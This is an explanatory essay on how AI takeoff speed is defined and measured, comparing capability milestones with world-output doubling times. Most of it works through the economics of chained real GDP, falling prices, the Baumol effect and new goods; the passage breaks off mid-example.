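# Measuring the speed of an AI takeoff: GDP, task coverage, compute, physical capital and energy

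## What takeoff speed means, and why world output became the usual measure

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a modest effect on the world to transforming it. People who forecast AI or work on its safety have argued since the 2000s about how long that period will last, usually calling a short one "fast" or "hard" and a long one "slow" or "soft". Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* points out that a faster takeoff gives people less warning before it is too late to reduce the risk. A faster takeoff also gives safety researchers less time with systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, and AI progress less time to spread around the world, so one company or country is more likely to end up far ahead.

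People who argue for "slow" or "fast" takeoff do not always mean the same thing by those words. Matthew Barnett compiled *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* after he asked such people to be specific and found that they often meant something quite different from what he had assumed. Some of the list's dozen or so definitions concern whether a single AI project or the whole economy takes off, and give no exact speed. Measuring speed requires a yardstick, which is a quantity whose growth represents the takeoff's progress, and a rule for judging from that growth how fast the takeoff is. Forecasters mostly use one of three rules: the time between two levels of AI capability, the time between two levels of impact on the world, or the way a quantity's doubling time shrinks.

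### Three ways to state a speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff speed by elapsed time. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, takeoff begins when a system reaches roughly human level and ends when it is strongly superintelligent, with an intelligence "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom chose these ranges with institutions in mind, since governments have time to react to a change that takes decades but not to one that finishes within a day.

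The start and end points of the interval are poorly defined. AI Impacts, a research group, treats Bostrom's bands as common usage but finds the criteria for a completed takeoff generally ambiguous. Ajeya Cotra, who has written several of the standard forecasts in this field, calls both "superintelligence" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can do) very slippery terms in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. She argues that it is hard to say how "super" an intelligence is without saying what it could achieve in the real world.

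Forecasters have since tried to define the start and end of a takeoff more precisely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as an AI that, in nearly every kind of mental work, is ahead of the top human performers by twice as much as they are ahead of a typical professional. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 30% chance that getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. These definitions are much more precise than "human level", though there is no agreed unit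 for measuring the gaps in ability.

The measured speed of a takeoff also depends heavily on the chosen end points. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives about even odds of a takeoff in under three years, counting from AI that can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that can do all of them. The chance drops to about 30% when Davidson counts from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research and development instead. His forecast is the same in both cases, but he expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, so the economy-wide count starts later.

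The time between two levels of impact depends on what people do with AI as well as on what AI can do. Davidson calls this "impact takeoff" and distinguishes it from "capabilities takeoff". His example of a significant impact is AI adding about $5 trillion a year to the world economy, and his example of a transformative one is growth at about ten times its usual rate. Capabilities takeoff could be fast and impact takeoff slow if regulation and safety concerns kept very capable AI out of the economy, then eased over many decades. Impact could also rise faster than capability if companies adopted advanced systems with shorter delays than they needed for primitive ones. Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important and harder to forecast.

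Both approaches require choosing a start point and an end point. Studying doubling times comes closest to avoiding that choice, and people most often apply this method to world output.

### What world output is

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Only final goods and services are included, to avoid double counting. The flour that a bakery buys, for example, enters GDP only as part of the price of the bread. Gross world product (GWP), or world output, is the sum of all countries' GDP, now somewhat over $100 trillion a year.

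Nominal GDP values output at the prices of the day, and real GDP removes the effect of rising or falling prices. Suppose an economy produces 100 loaves of bread at $2 one year and 110 loaves at $2.20 the next. Nominal GDP rises from $200 to $242, or 21%. Real GDP rises by 10%, because there are 10% more loaves. All the growth rates in the takeoff debate are meant to be real ones. The calculation is harder with millions of products whose prices move in different directions, because statisticians have to decide how much each product counts. Their usual method, chain-weighting, gives surprising results when some prices collapse.

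GDP is also a flow, an amount per year. Factories, houses and computer chips are stocks, amounts that exist at a given moment. A country can double its output without doubling its machines if it runs them harder or invents better uses for them.

The last distinction, between the level of output and its growth rate, causes avoidable confusion. An invention that makes everyone 20% more productive and then has no further effect raises the level of output permanently, but it raises the growth rate only while it spreads. If it spreads over twenty years, growth is a little under one percentage point higher during those years. If it spreads in a single year, growth rises by about 20 points and then falls back. A single year of very fast growth can therefore reflect either a permanent rise in the growth rate or a one-time rise in the level of output.

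### Christiano's definition

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He added that in a slow takeoff an eight-year doubling would likewise come before a two-year doubling, and so on. A takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling happens without a complete four-year doubling before it. Barnett notes a third possibility, that output may never double in a year, which he calls "no takeoff".

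Christiano argued that incredibly powerful AI would make the world economy grow much faster, and he took this growth to be a good barometer for the AI's other consequences, including large military advantages. He wanted to show that the world would change before such systems existed. A somewhat worse version of a technology is easier to build, so people build it earlier, and a somewhat worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would still have a very large impact (a step that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of fast takeoff, disputes in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021)). AI that is merely very powerful might bring growth of 50% a year, and Christiano expected it to arrive years, rather than months or decades, before AI that brings 100%. He was arguing against the view that growth would go from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of growth around 30%.

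"Slow" is an unfortunate word for a smooth takeoff. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that such a takeoff may well finish at an earlier date. Davidson similarly reasons that, for a given difficulty of building AGI, an abrupt takeoff implies a longer wait for AGI, because the earlier systems do less to speed up AI development.

If output grows by a fraction r each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + r) years. For growth at a steady continuous rate g, the doubling time is ln 2 / g, which is the basis for the rule of thumb of dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate. For yearly growth, that rule works well at 3% and badly at 100%. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.189), and doubling in one year requires 100%. At 30% a year, output doubles in about 2.6 years.

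| Growth per year | Doubling time | Where it comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | roughly the recent pace of world output |
| 9% | 8 years | Christiano's eight-year doubling |
| 19% | 4 years | Christiano's four-year doubling |
| 30% | 2.6 years | threshold for explosive growth |
| 41% | 2 years | Christiano's two-year doubling |
| 100% | 1 year | Christiano's one-year doubling |

Growth does not have to be even across the four years. Rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and then 45% also double output in four years. If output then grows 100% in the fifth year, the takeoff still counts as slow, though most people would not call it that.

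A post titled *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects that AI might progress gradually and yet barely show up in GDP until it is close to transformative. Christiano's reply uses a toy model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labor, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI and human output are equal, say at 100 each, because the total then goes from 200 to 400. Four years earlier, AI output was about 1 and human output, if it grows at 3% a year, was about 89. The total therefore more than doubled in those four years, from about 90 to 200, and the takeoff is just barely slow. If AI output instead quadruples every year, the one-year doubling begins earlier, when AI output is only 50 and human output is 100. In the four years before that, the total rises from about 89 to 150, which is less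 than a doubling, so the takeoff is fast. The line between slow and fast in this model therefore lies near a tripling of AI output each year. Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 40–50%, up from his original 30%, with almost all of that probability on scenarios quite close to the line, where the label is not very informative.

Davidson draws a less sharp line between fast and slow takeoff, using the ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. His best guess is a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 during the transition and then ratios slightly below 2, though he gives more than a 20% chance to a ratio above 8.

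Davidson worked out historical doubling times for world output from a long data series by the economist David Roodman. Output would take 223 years to double at the pace of 1500–1820, 83 years at the pace of 1820–1870, and 33 years at the pace of 1870–1913. The ratio of each doubling time to the next is therefore between 2 and 3. Since 1913 every ratio has stayed below 2, and the shortest doubling time in the whole series is the 15 years up to 1977, still far longer than four years. AI Impacts found a plausible case of a ratio above 4 around the agricultural revolution, but the evidence for output in that period is thin.

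### Explosive growth and the tenfold acceleration

Other work sets a threshold for the growth rate itself. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines "explosive growth" as world output growing by more than 30% a year. The figure goes back to Cotra, who defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives world output to grow at about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. She wanted a definition that did not depend on how the AI worked.

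People often leave out the part of Cotra's definition that assumes wide adoption. As quoted in Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the software would have to cause a tenfold acceleration if people used it everywhere it was profitable. An AI could meet that definition in a laboratory while measured growth was still 3%. Davidson's threshold depends on what the world economy actually does, so the two can give dates years apart.

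A tenfold increase in growth has some basis in history. In Roodman's data, growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The next tenfold increase would bring it to 30%, and the second took far less time than the first. But GDP per person in the richest economies has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. Davidson gives weight to both patterns and concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

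Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, keep the 30% threshold but require world output, adjusted for inflation, to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Suppose a disaster cuts output from 100 to 60, and a recovery then brings it back to 90. Output grows 50% in the recovery year but remains below its earlier peak. The plain 30% rule would count this as explosive growth, while Erdil and Besiroglu's rule would require output to exceed 130. Christiano's wording, read literally, has the same flaw as the plain rule, since an economy that halves and then recovers within a year has doubled in a year. Erdil and Besiroglu also require output to be measured by statistical agencies working under conditions at least as good as in today's richest economies, with proper sampling and with new products included. Including new products matters because an agency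 that takes years to add them to its data could miss a good part of an AI boom.

### The case for output

World output became the usual measure of takeoff speed for good reasons. It covers every sector, so someone who uses it does not have to guess whether AI will first transform software, drug development or trucking. It also weighs advances in different sectors by what buyers pay, whereas a benchmark of AI ability would need someone to judge their relative importance.

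World output also has a long record, with estimates going back about 10,000 years. The early ones are rough reconstructions, but the figures for the last century are good enough to show what growth is normal. According to Davidson, world growth last exceeded 5% in a single year in 2006, and its five-year average last did so in 1974. A steady baseline makes it easier to tell whether AI has caused a change. Davidson expects growth to hold steady or slow down without advanced AI or a few other possible breakthroughs, such as radical biotechnology, so if growth accelerates and there is no other apparent cause, most of the acceleration can be attributed to AI.

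Economists already think in terms of output growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what happens in growth models when machines can do essentially all work, and report that automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically. A forecaster who measures takeoff by output can draw on that body of theory.

World output also makes it easier to bet on takeoff speed. Two people who disagree about a four-year doubling of output can write down their terms today and look up the answer later, whereas they might never agree on whether "superintelligence" had arrived. The forecasting site Metaculus has questions built on Christiano's definition and on Barnett's "no takeoff".

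The barometer argument is the most important and the least secure. In Davidson's version, GDP correlates with military power, technological progress and the total productive capacity of civilization. That correlation has held over a long stretch of history, but it might not hold during a takeoff, and Davidson has doubts himself. In his growth model, with machinery and technology held fixed, even an infinite amount of AI thinking multiplies GDP only about fourfold, so AI abilities could rise sharply while output grew slowly. He therefore puts capability measures first and reports GDP alongside them. Cotra also calls world output really important but bases her argument on physical technology. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year.

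### Five tests for a yardstick

Output is thus one candidate among several, and it helps to put the same five questions to each.

A well-defined measure of takeoff speed should give two people with the same data the same answer. Bostrom's end points do badly by this standard. Christiano's definition does much better, although it has every ambiguity of the term "world output".

One test of a measure of takeoff speed is whether it tracks what people care about, which is mostly safety, military power, living standards, jobs and the time left to respond, rather than national accounts. A measure may track one of these closely and another hardly at all. For example, physical technology is probably a better guide to weapons than to wages.

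Davidson concedes that economic measures lag and may show a change only long after dangerous capabilities exist, and Kokotajlo makes this lag his main objection to GDP. The lag matters less to a historian, who can wait for revised figures, than to a regulator who needs a year to bring a rule into force.

Davidson would like to measure the collective ability of all AI systems across all cognitive tasks, but he says he knows of no straightforward way to do it. Statistical agencies already publish GDP, though with a delay and with later revisions that can be large.

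Whether interested parties can game a measure hardly matters if it is used only for forecasting, but it matters a great deal once a law or a company's safety commitment depends on the number, because somebody then gains by keeping it above or below a threshold. A single company can do little to shift the GDP of a large country, but it can change its own AI revenue a lot without changing what its systems do. For example, if it sells a model's work to another firm, the sale counts as revenue, but if it buys that firm, the same work becomes an internal transfer and no longer counts.

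## How real GDP is added up when some prices collapse

World output combines quantities that have no common unit, such as tons of steel, hours of nursing and answers from a chatbot. Statisticians add them up by valuing each at its price. The choice of which year's prices to use makes little difference while relative prices change slowly, but it matters a lot when one price falls tenfold every year. In the example below, the same three years of output show growth of 9% or about 1,630%, depending on the prices used.

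### Growth as a weighted average of quantities

Total spending E is the sum of price times quantity over all goods, E = Σ p × q. Suppose prices stay still while each quantity changes by a small amount Δq. Spending then changes by Σ p × Δq. Divide that by E, multiply and divide each term by q, and the result is:

real growth = Σ (p × q / E) × (Δq / q) = Σ s × g

Here s is a good's share of all spending, and g is the growth rate of its quantity. Real growth is therefore the average growth rate of all the quantities, weighted by their shares of spending. The economist Philip Trammell uses the same formula for consumption. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), he gives the example of a good that takes 20% of spending, so 1% more of it adds 0.2% to real consumption.

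Even very fast growth in a good's output adds little to GDP growth if the good is a small share of spending. Quality-adjusted US computer output grew 60% a year in 1996–98. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculates that this added only 0.6 percentage points to GDP growth of 3.8%, which implies that computers made up about 1% of spending.

Spending shares make sensible weights because a good's price is roughly what buyers would pay for one more unit. Trammell shows that the weighted average is a consistent measure of how well off people are if they all have the same preferences and would keep the same spending shares however rich they became. Neither condition holds (rich people, for example, spend a smaller share of their money on basic food), and this matters most when new goods appear.

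### Which year's prices

The formula is exact only for very small changes. Over a whole year, prices and spending shares move, and statisticians have to decide which ones to use. BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023), part of the handbook of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, illustrates the problem with fruit. In year 1 an economy produces 10 apples at $0.20 each and 30 oranges at $0.10. In year 2 it produces 20 apples at $0.25 and 20 oranges at $0.20. There are four common ways to calculate the growth of fruit output:

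- First-year prices (a Laspeyres index) value both years' fruit at year 1 prices. Output goes from $5.00 to $6.00, a rise of 20%.
- Last-year prices (a Paasche index) value both years' fruit at year 2 prices. Output goes from $8.50 to $9.00, a rise of 5.9%.
- A Fisher index is the geometric mean of those two, √(1.200 × 1.059) = 1.127, a rise of 12.7%.
- A Törnqvist index applies the share-weighted formula, using the average of each good's shares in the two years. The logarithm of the growth factor is Σ ½(s₁ + s₂) × ln(q₂/q₁), which here also gives 12.7%.

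Real GDP usually grows fastest when it is calculated with first-year prices. People buy more of whatever has become relatively cheap, but the calculation still uses its old, relatively high price. Economists call this substitution bias. Even so, Jack Triplett points out in a note in Landefeld and Parker's *Preview of the Comprehensive Revision of the National Income and Product Accounts* that each year's prices are equally valid, so last-year prices are no more correct. He adds that real GDP, unlike spending, cannot be observed directly, even in principle, and always has to be calculated with a formula that somebody has chosen.

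To measure growth over longer periods, statisticians use chain-weighting. They calculate growth for each pair of neighboring years, using only the prices of those two years, and then multiply the growth factors together. Chained growth for a decade such as the 1960s or the 1990s therefore uses prices from that decade.

### Why the US agency changed its method in 1996

Until 1996 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year, which it moved forward about every five years. Falling computer prices made this unworkable. Whelan recalculated US growth for 1998 with different base years and got 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. The last figure is above the threshold for explosive growth.

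Each change of base year also revised estimates of past growth. Steindel reports in *Chain-weighting*, a December 1995 explanation for the public, that moving the base from 1982 to 1987 cut estimated growth for 1982–88 by an average of 0.3 percentage points a year. Freezing the base year would have prevented these revisions but worsened the distortion from using old prices. Steindel imagines a factory that can make either computers or widgets with the same materials and labor. In 1995 the two products sell for the same price, so switching from widgets to computers doesn't raise the value of the factory's output. A statistician using prices from 1987, when computers cost more than widgets, would still record a rise in real output.

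BEA now calculates each year's growth with a Fisher index and chains the results. Growth in 1998, for example, depends only on prices and quantities in 1997 and 1998, so changing the base year no longer alters it. Jones (2002) reports in *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* that the economy grew just under 4% in 1998 on this measure.

Critics of the change thought high technology was setting off a growth spurt that the new method would hide, a complaint that resembles one people now make about AI. Steindel answered that there was surprisingly little quantitative evidence of a spurt, and that simply updating the base year would also have lowered the growth figures. The critics had a point about the spurt, but economists could still see it under the new method. By 2000, Whelan could cite three studies that found high technology central to the acceleration of productivity since the mid-1990s.

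### An economy of AI services and human care

Computers were about 1% of spending. AI could affect a much larger part of the economy, and its price could fall faster. A more extreme, hypothetical case is an economy with two goods, AI services and human care, where people start by spending half their money on each. The quantity of care grows 2% a year, and the price of AI services relative to care falls tenfold every year.

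How much more AI people buy depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers shift toward a good that has become relatively cheap. With an elasticity of σ, a tenfold fall in the relative price raises the relative quantity by a factor of 10^σ. If σ is 0.5, AI services are a poor substitute for care, and their quantity relative to care rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.16, each year. Care grows by 2% a year, so AI output multiplies by 3.23 a year, a constant growth rate of 223%.

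Each year, people buy 3.16 times as much AI relative to care, but the relative price of AI falls by 90%, so the ratio of AI spending to care spending falls to 0.316 of its previous value. The ratio starts at 1 and falls to 0.316, 0.1 and 0.032 over the next three years.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of AI services | 1 | 3.23 | 10.4 | 33.6 |
| Quantity of human care | 1 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
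| Price of AI relative to care | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| AI's share of spending | 50% | 24% | 9% | 3% |
| Growth at first-year prices | | 112% | 170% | 203% |
| Growth, chained (Törnqvist) | | 56% | 23% | 9% |
| Growth at last-year prices | | 2.2% | 2.7% | 4.2% |

At first-year prices the two goods have equal weights, so after three years output is ½ × 33.6 + ½ × 1.06, or 17.3 times its starting level. At last-year prices a unit of AI is worth a thousandth of a unit of care, so output is (1.06 + 0.034) / (1 + 0.001), or 1.09 times its starting level.

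The chained figure uses AI's average share in each year, which is 37% in the first, halfway between 50% and 24%. The logarithm of that year's growth factor is 0.37 × ln 3.23 + 0.63 × ln 1.02, or about 0.446, which means growth of 56%. The same calculation gives 23% and then 9% for the next two years. Multiplying the three unrounded growth factors gives output 2.1 times its starting level.

The table also shows growth speeding up at first-year prices and at last-year prices but slowing down in the chained series, even though AI output grows at the same rate throughout. A forecaster looking for shrinking doubling times would find them in both fixed-price series. The chained series would instead show one year above the 30% threshold for explosive growth, followed by a steep decline in the growth rate.

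The result also depends on the chaining formula. The Fisher index, which BEA uses, gives growth of 61%, 30% and 13%, for a total factor of 2.36 instead of 2.1. Whelan calls the Törnqvist index a very close approximation to the Fisher index, which is true for ordinary price changes but not for a tenfold change within one year. If statisticians updated the prices more and more often, both formulas would approach 2.06, the exact answer for buyers with a constant elasticity of 0.5. Annual chaining therefore overstates growth in this example. BEA also calculates quarterly growth, but it adjusts those figures to agree with the annual ones, so they would not remove the error.

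The exact index in this example is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which cannot exceed twice the smaller one. Even an infinite supply of AI services would therefore only double output, apart from care's own growth. Most of that doubling has happened by the third year. AI has caused a one-time rise in the level of output, after which growth stays close to 2% a year however fast AI output grows.

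When real GDP is chained, its parts no longer add up to the total. Measured in first-year prices, AI output after three years is worth 16.8 times the economy's starting output, while the chained total for the whole economy is only 2.1 times that starting output. Comparing the two figures would make AI seem eight times as large as the whole economy. People have made this kind of mistake with real data. Whelan shows that subtracting real computer output from real GDP makes the rest of the US economy appear to grow 2.1% a year in 1996–98, when the correct figure is 3.2%. AI's share of actual spending shows how large it is in the economy, and the contributions to growth that BEA publishes show how much it adds to growth.

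### What changes with a higher elasticity

The slowdown in chained growth comes from the low elasticity. With an elasticity of exactly one, falling prices and rising quantities offset each other, so spending shares stay constant. Jones describes such an economy, in which people always spend half their income on computers and half on oranges. Computer output grows 10% a year, while orange output stays flat. Chained growth is 5% every year. Growth at the first year's prices climbs toward 10%, because computers make up more and more of the total at those prices, even though people still spend half their income on oranges.

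When the elasticity is above one, a good's share of spending rises as its price falls, so chained growth speeds up toward the good's own growth rate. The next table shows chained growth in each of the three years for the economy of AI and care, and for a version in which AI starts at only 1% of spending. The relative price of AI falls tenfold a year in every case.

| Elasticity | Growth of AI output per year | Chained growth, AI starts at 50% of spending | Chained growth, AI starts at 1% of spending |
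|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 223% | 56%, 23%, 9% | 2.8%, 2.2%, 2.1% |
| 1 | 920% | 223% every year | 4.4% every year |
| 2 | 10,100% | about 2,500%, 8,000%, 9,800% | about 29%, 300%, 2,500% |

The same price falls can therefore raise growth imperceptibly or make it explosive. The sector's initial size also matters, but a small sector soon becomes large if the elasticity is high.

For several decades, computers behaved more like the lower rows than the top one. In Steindel's data, computer prices fell 11% a year in 1985–95 while real spending on computers rose 20.9% a year, so the money businesses spent on them rose about 8% a year. Whelan finds that information-processing equipment rose from 22% of all equipment spending in 1970 to 34% in 1998. These figures show that a good can become drastically cheaper for a long time without losing its weight in GDP, but they are not clean estimates of an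 elasticity, because incomes were growing and people were finding new uses for computers at the same time.

That weight may still fall later. Trammell cites Bessen's research on major categories of goods whose share of spending rose as they became abundant, then fell as people came close to wanting no more. If AI services followed that pattern, chained growth would rise sharply at first and then fade, even without any slowdown in AI.

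### The Baumol effect

The Baumol effect is the tendency of goods whose production improves slowly to take up a growing share of spending, and so to hold back measured growth. It is named after the economist William Baumol, whose best-known example was live music. A string quartet still needs four players and about as much time to play a piece as it did two hundred years ago. But the players could work in industries where output per worker has risen many times over, so their pay has to keep up with pay in those industries. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and if people keep going to them, concerts take up more of their spending.

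In the economy of AI and care, with an elasticity of 0.5, care has the same role as the concert. Its share of spending rises from 50% to 97% in three years, so its 2% growth rate increasingly dominates the average. This happens only if one good grows slowly and has no close substitutes. If AI services could readily replace human care, people would switch to them and the effect would disappear.

People who doubt that AI will bring explosive growth often rely on the Baumol effect. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) summarizes their usual argument that growth will not speed up much if AI leaves even a few things that only humans can make and for which buyers see no good substitute. The usual reply is that no human-only good seems to meet both conditions strongly. Handmade crafts, for example, will always require human labor, but most people can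 do without them. Trammell thinks new goods could cause the effect even after AI has automated everything.

Goods in fixed supply are the extreme case, because their growth rate is zero. Trammell's examples include natural beaches, historical artifacts, cleared flight paths for private jets, some aspects of governance and "the human touch". He gives about a one in three chance that a good of this kind permanently limits GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. Governments could remove some of these limits by banning people from renting out beaches and selling artifacts. Those goods would then drop out of GDP and real growth could explode again, though everybody who likes beaches would be worse off.

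In that example, the Baumol effect mostly reflects a real limit on consumers' gains rather than a defect in the statistics. If people regard AI services as a poor substitute for care, having 34 times as many AI services makes them only about twice as well off, so the modest gain in chained GDP is accurate. But chained GDP is a poor guide to what the AI systems could do for an army or a laboratory, because that has little to do with their share of consumer spending. The objection is therefore serious for forecasters who use GDP to gauge AI's other consequences, and much weaker for those who want to know about living standards.

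### Wentworth's argument that smooth GDP says little about technology

Some forecasters think AI will probably bring smooth growth because real GDP grew smoothly through several past upheavals in technology. Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, argues that this evidence is almost worthless.

He begins by noting that official US real GDP is only about six times what it was in 1960. Yet a laptop, a smartphone or an internet connection would each have cost at least a hundred times an average annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made one at all. Measured at those prices, output would have grown by a factor of hundreds.

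Wentworth explains the gap with an economy that produces 3 units of apples and 3 of brass, each at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to $0.10, and people buy 15 units of it, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same. Output triples at the old prices, from $6 to $18, but grows by only 36% at the new prices, from $3.30 to $4.50. The more a good's price falls, the less the good counts afterward. Wentworth concludes that real GDP mainly measures the goods that technology has revolutionized least. He argues that it would still look smooth after a huge jump in AI, because something, such as paintings by the old masters, would remain hard to produce.

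Wentworth's argument is weaker against chained GDP, which the United States and most other rich countries publish. It depends partly on valuing past output at recent prices, which make early transistors almost worthless. A chained index keeps the weight those transistors had at the time, even after their prices fall. In the brass economy, a Fisher index gives growth of 102%, much closer to a tripling than 36% is. Wentworth acknowledges that BEA chains its figures, but he thinks his conclusion still holds over long periods, because rapid growth in one sector would raise GDP growth for a few years until falling prices reduced that sector's weight.

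The economy of AI and care follows that pattern only if the elasticity is below one. The elasticity is also below one in Wentworth's example, at about 0.7. Brass becomes ten times cheaper and people buy only five times as much, so its share of spending falls from a half to a third. If people had bought twenty times as much, its share would have risen to two thirds.

His conclusion also depends on how large the sector is when its price collapses. If AI starts at 1% of spending and the elasticity is 0.5, chained growth rises from 2% to 2.8% and then falls back almost to 2%, which nobody would notice on a GDP curve, even though AI output rises 34-fold. If AI starts at half of spending, the same collapse produces a year of 56% growth. The smooth GDP record is therefore good evidence that no large sector has suddenly become ten times cheaper, but very weak evidence about sudden progress in small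 sectors. AI is likely to be a small sector when its most important advances begin.

### Valuing output at old prices

Chained GDP may miss a technological revolution, and one alternative is to value output at old prices. Wentworth suggests using GDP at 1960 prices to show how strange the present would look to someone from 1960, though not to measure how much better life has become. In the same way, future GDP at today's prices would show how strange the future will look to us.

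In a comment on Trammell's essay, the physicist Jess Riedel values today's transistor production at 1949 prices. A transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949, and the world now makes almost a sextillion (10²¹) a year, so a year's production would be worth nearly 10²⁴ dollars, about ten billion times current world output. (Riedel writes "an octillion dollars", which is a thousand times too high.) Nobody would ever have paid that much, since the price was $1,000 because transistors were scarce, and people bought so many only because the price fell. Whelan makes the same objection to valuing the computers of 1998 at 1992 prices.

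In Trammell's counterexample, the oceans turn into orange juice. At the old price of $2 a liter, the juice would add more than ten million times the world's annual output to GDP. Yet people near the coast would have free orange juice, and little else about the economy would have changed. A chained index handles this much better, because once the juice is free, nobody spends money on it and its weight in the index is zero.

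Trammell also rejects the narrower claim that GDP measured at old prices indicates how strange the future will look. If somebody found a much cheaper way to make caviar and invented a car that runs on it, people would burn huge amounts of caviar. GDP at the old prices might then rise enormously, even though the streets looked much as they do now.

The opposite correction also fails. Riedel considers measuring growth by how many times over the economy of a future year could buy everything produced today, at that future year's prices. This is the same as measuring growth at the final year's prices, which gives a factor of 1.09 in the economy of AI and care. Almost all of the cost of today's basket comes to depend on the goods whose prices fall most slowly, so the Baumol effect is even stronger than in a chained index.

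Chaining is thus a better compromise than either set of fixed prices, though it cannot make GDP a measure of technology. Trammell, one of chaining's harshest critics, tentatively accepts that chained growth may be a fair guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, if people give things attention roughly in proportion to what they spend on them. Wentworth wanted to use old prices for this purpose.

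## Why new goods can slow GDP growth while people grow better off

Chain-weighting works fairly well when the prices of familiar goods collapse, but much less well when people keep inventing new goods. Philip Trammell argues that new technology could make nearly everyone far better off while real GDP growth stays the same or falls, even after machines have taken over all production. He made this argument in his February 2025 post and extended it in his August 2026 essay.

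Trammell doubts that GDP can rank possible futures, though he accepts that it tracks prosperity in most of the comparisons economists make. Someone about to land in a random country, a random year within a decade, or a random century should hope for one with a high GDP. But if a caller from 2046 were about to tell us which of two technological paths the world had taken, Trammell thinks we should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth. People who forecast takeoff also compare possible futures whenever they call one scenario faster than another.

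### When real consumption is a consistent quantity

The statistics work perfectly in one case, when everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic, meaning that people keep the same spending shares however rich they become. Economists can then describe these preferences with a utility function U, a formula that gives a higher number to bundles of goods that people like better. They can scale U so that doubling the quantity of every good doubles U, though this does not mean people become twice as happy.

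Real consumption growth is the average growth rate of all quantities, weighted by spending shares. Buyers adjust their purchases until each good's price is proportional to its marginal utility Uᵢ, the extra utility from one more unit. A good with quantity xᵢ therefore has a spending share of Uᵢxᵢ / Σ Uⱼxⱼ. Because doubling all quantities doubles U, a theorem of Euler's makes the sum in the denominator equal to U itself. The result is:

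real consumption growth = Σ (Uᵢxᵢ / U) × (Δxᵢ / xᵢ) = Σ UᵢΔxᵢ / U = ΔU / U

Real consumption thus grows at the same rate as utility, U. U depends only on what people consume now, so the path they took to that level of consumption doesn't matter. For example, let U be the square root of the product of food and music. Quadrupling the food doubles U, and quadrupling the music doubles it again. Real consumption ends up four times as high whichever comes first.

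Nobody has preferences like these. In a 2025 interview with the research group Epoch AI, Trammell gave the example of the Golden Horde, a successor to Genghis Khan's empire, supposing that its people consumed only horses. Ten horses are better than five, but no number of horses would make a rider as well off as a middle-class American today. Yet with enough horses, an index that doubles whenever the number of horses doubles would exceed any figure for modern America.

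Unless everyone has the same homothetic preferences and those preferences never change, chained growth depends on the order of events. Trammell imagines two histories of the United States that are identical, atom for atom, in 1950 and in 2025, but in one of them the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. Statisticians with perfect data could still find different total growth in the two histories. One could get any total by choosing the events in between, and Trammell concludes that real GDP "is not a quantity". His interviewer, Anson Ho, thought this was partly a matter of wording. Physicists call work a quantity, although the work done in moving an object can depend on its path. That seems right about the word, but people rarely use GDP with path dependence in mind. They treat it as a measure of how much an economy has, so two economies that have the same things should get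 the same number.

### Food and string quartets

Trammell's main example starts with a single good, food, whose quantity grows 5% a year. Somebody then invents the string quartet. Once there are a fair number of performances, their quantity grows 1% a year. People enjoy both goods, but they can get only so much out of either one in a day. If c is the quantity of a good, its utility is:

u(c) = ū + (c + c̄)^(1 − θ) / (1 − θ), with θ greater than 1

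Here ū is a ceiling that utility approaches but never reaches, θ controls how quickly people tire of the good, and c̄ is a constant set so that consuming none of the good gives zero utility. Total utility is the sum of the utilities from the two goods.

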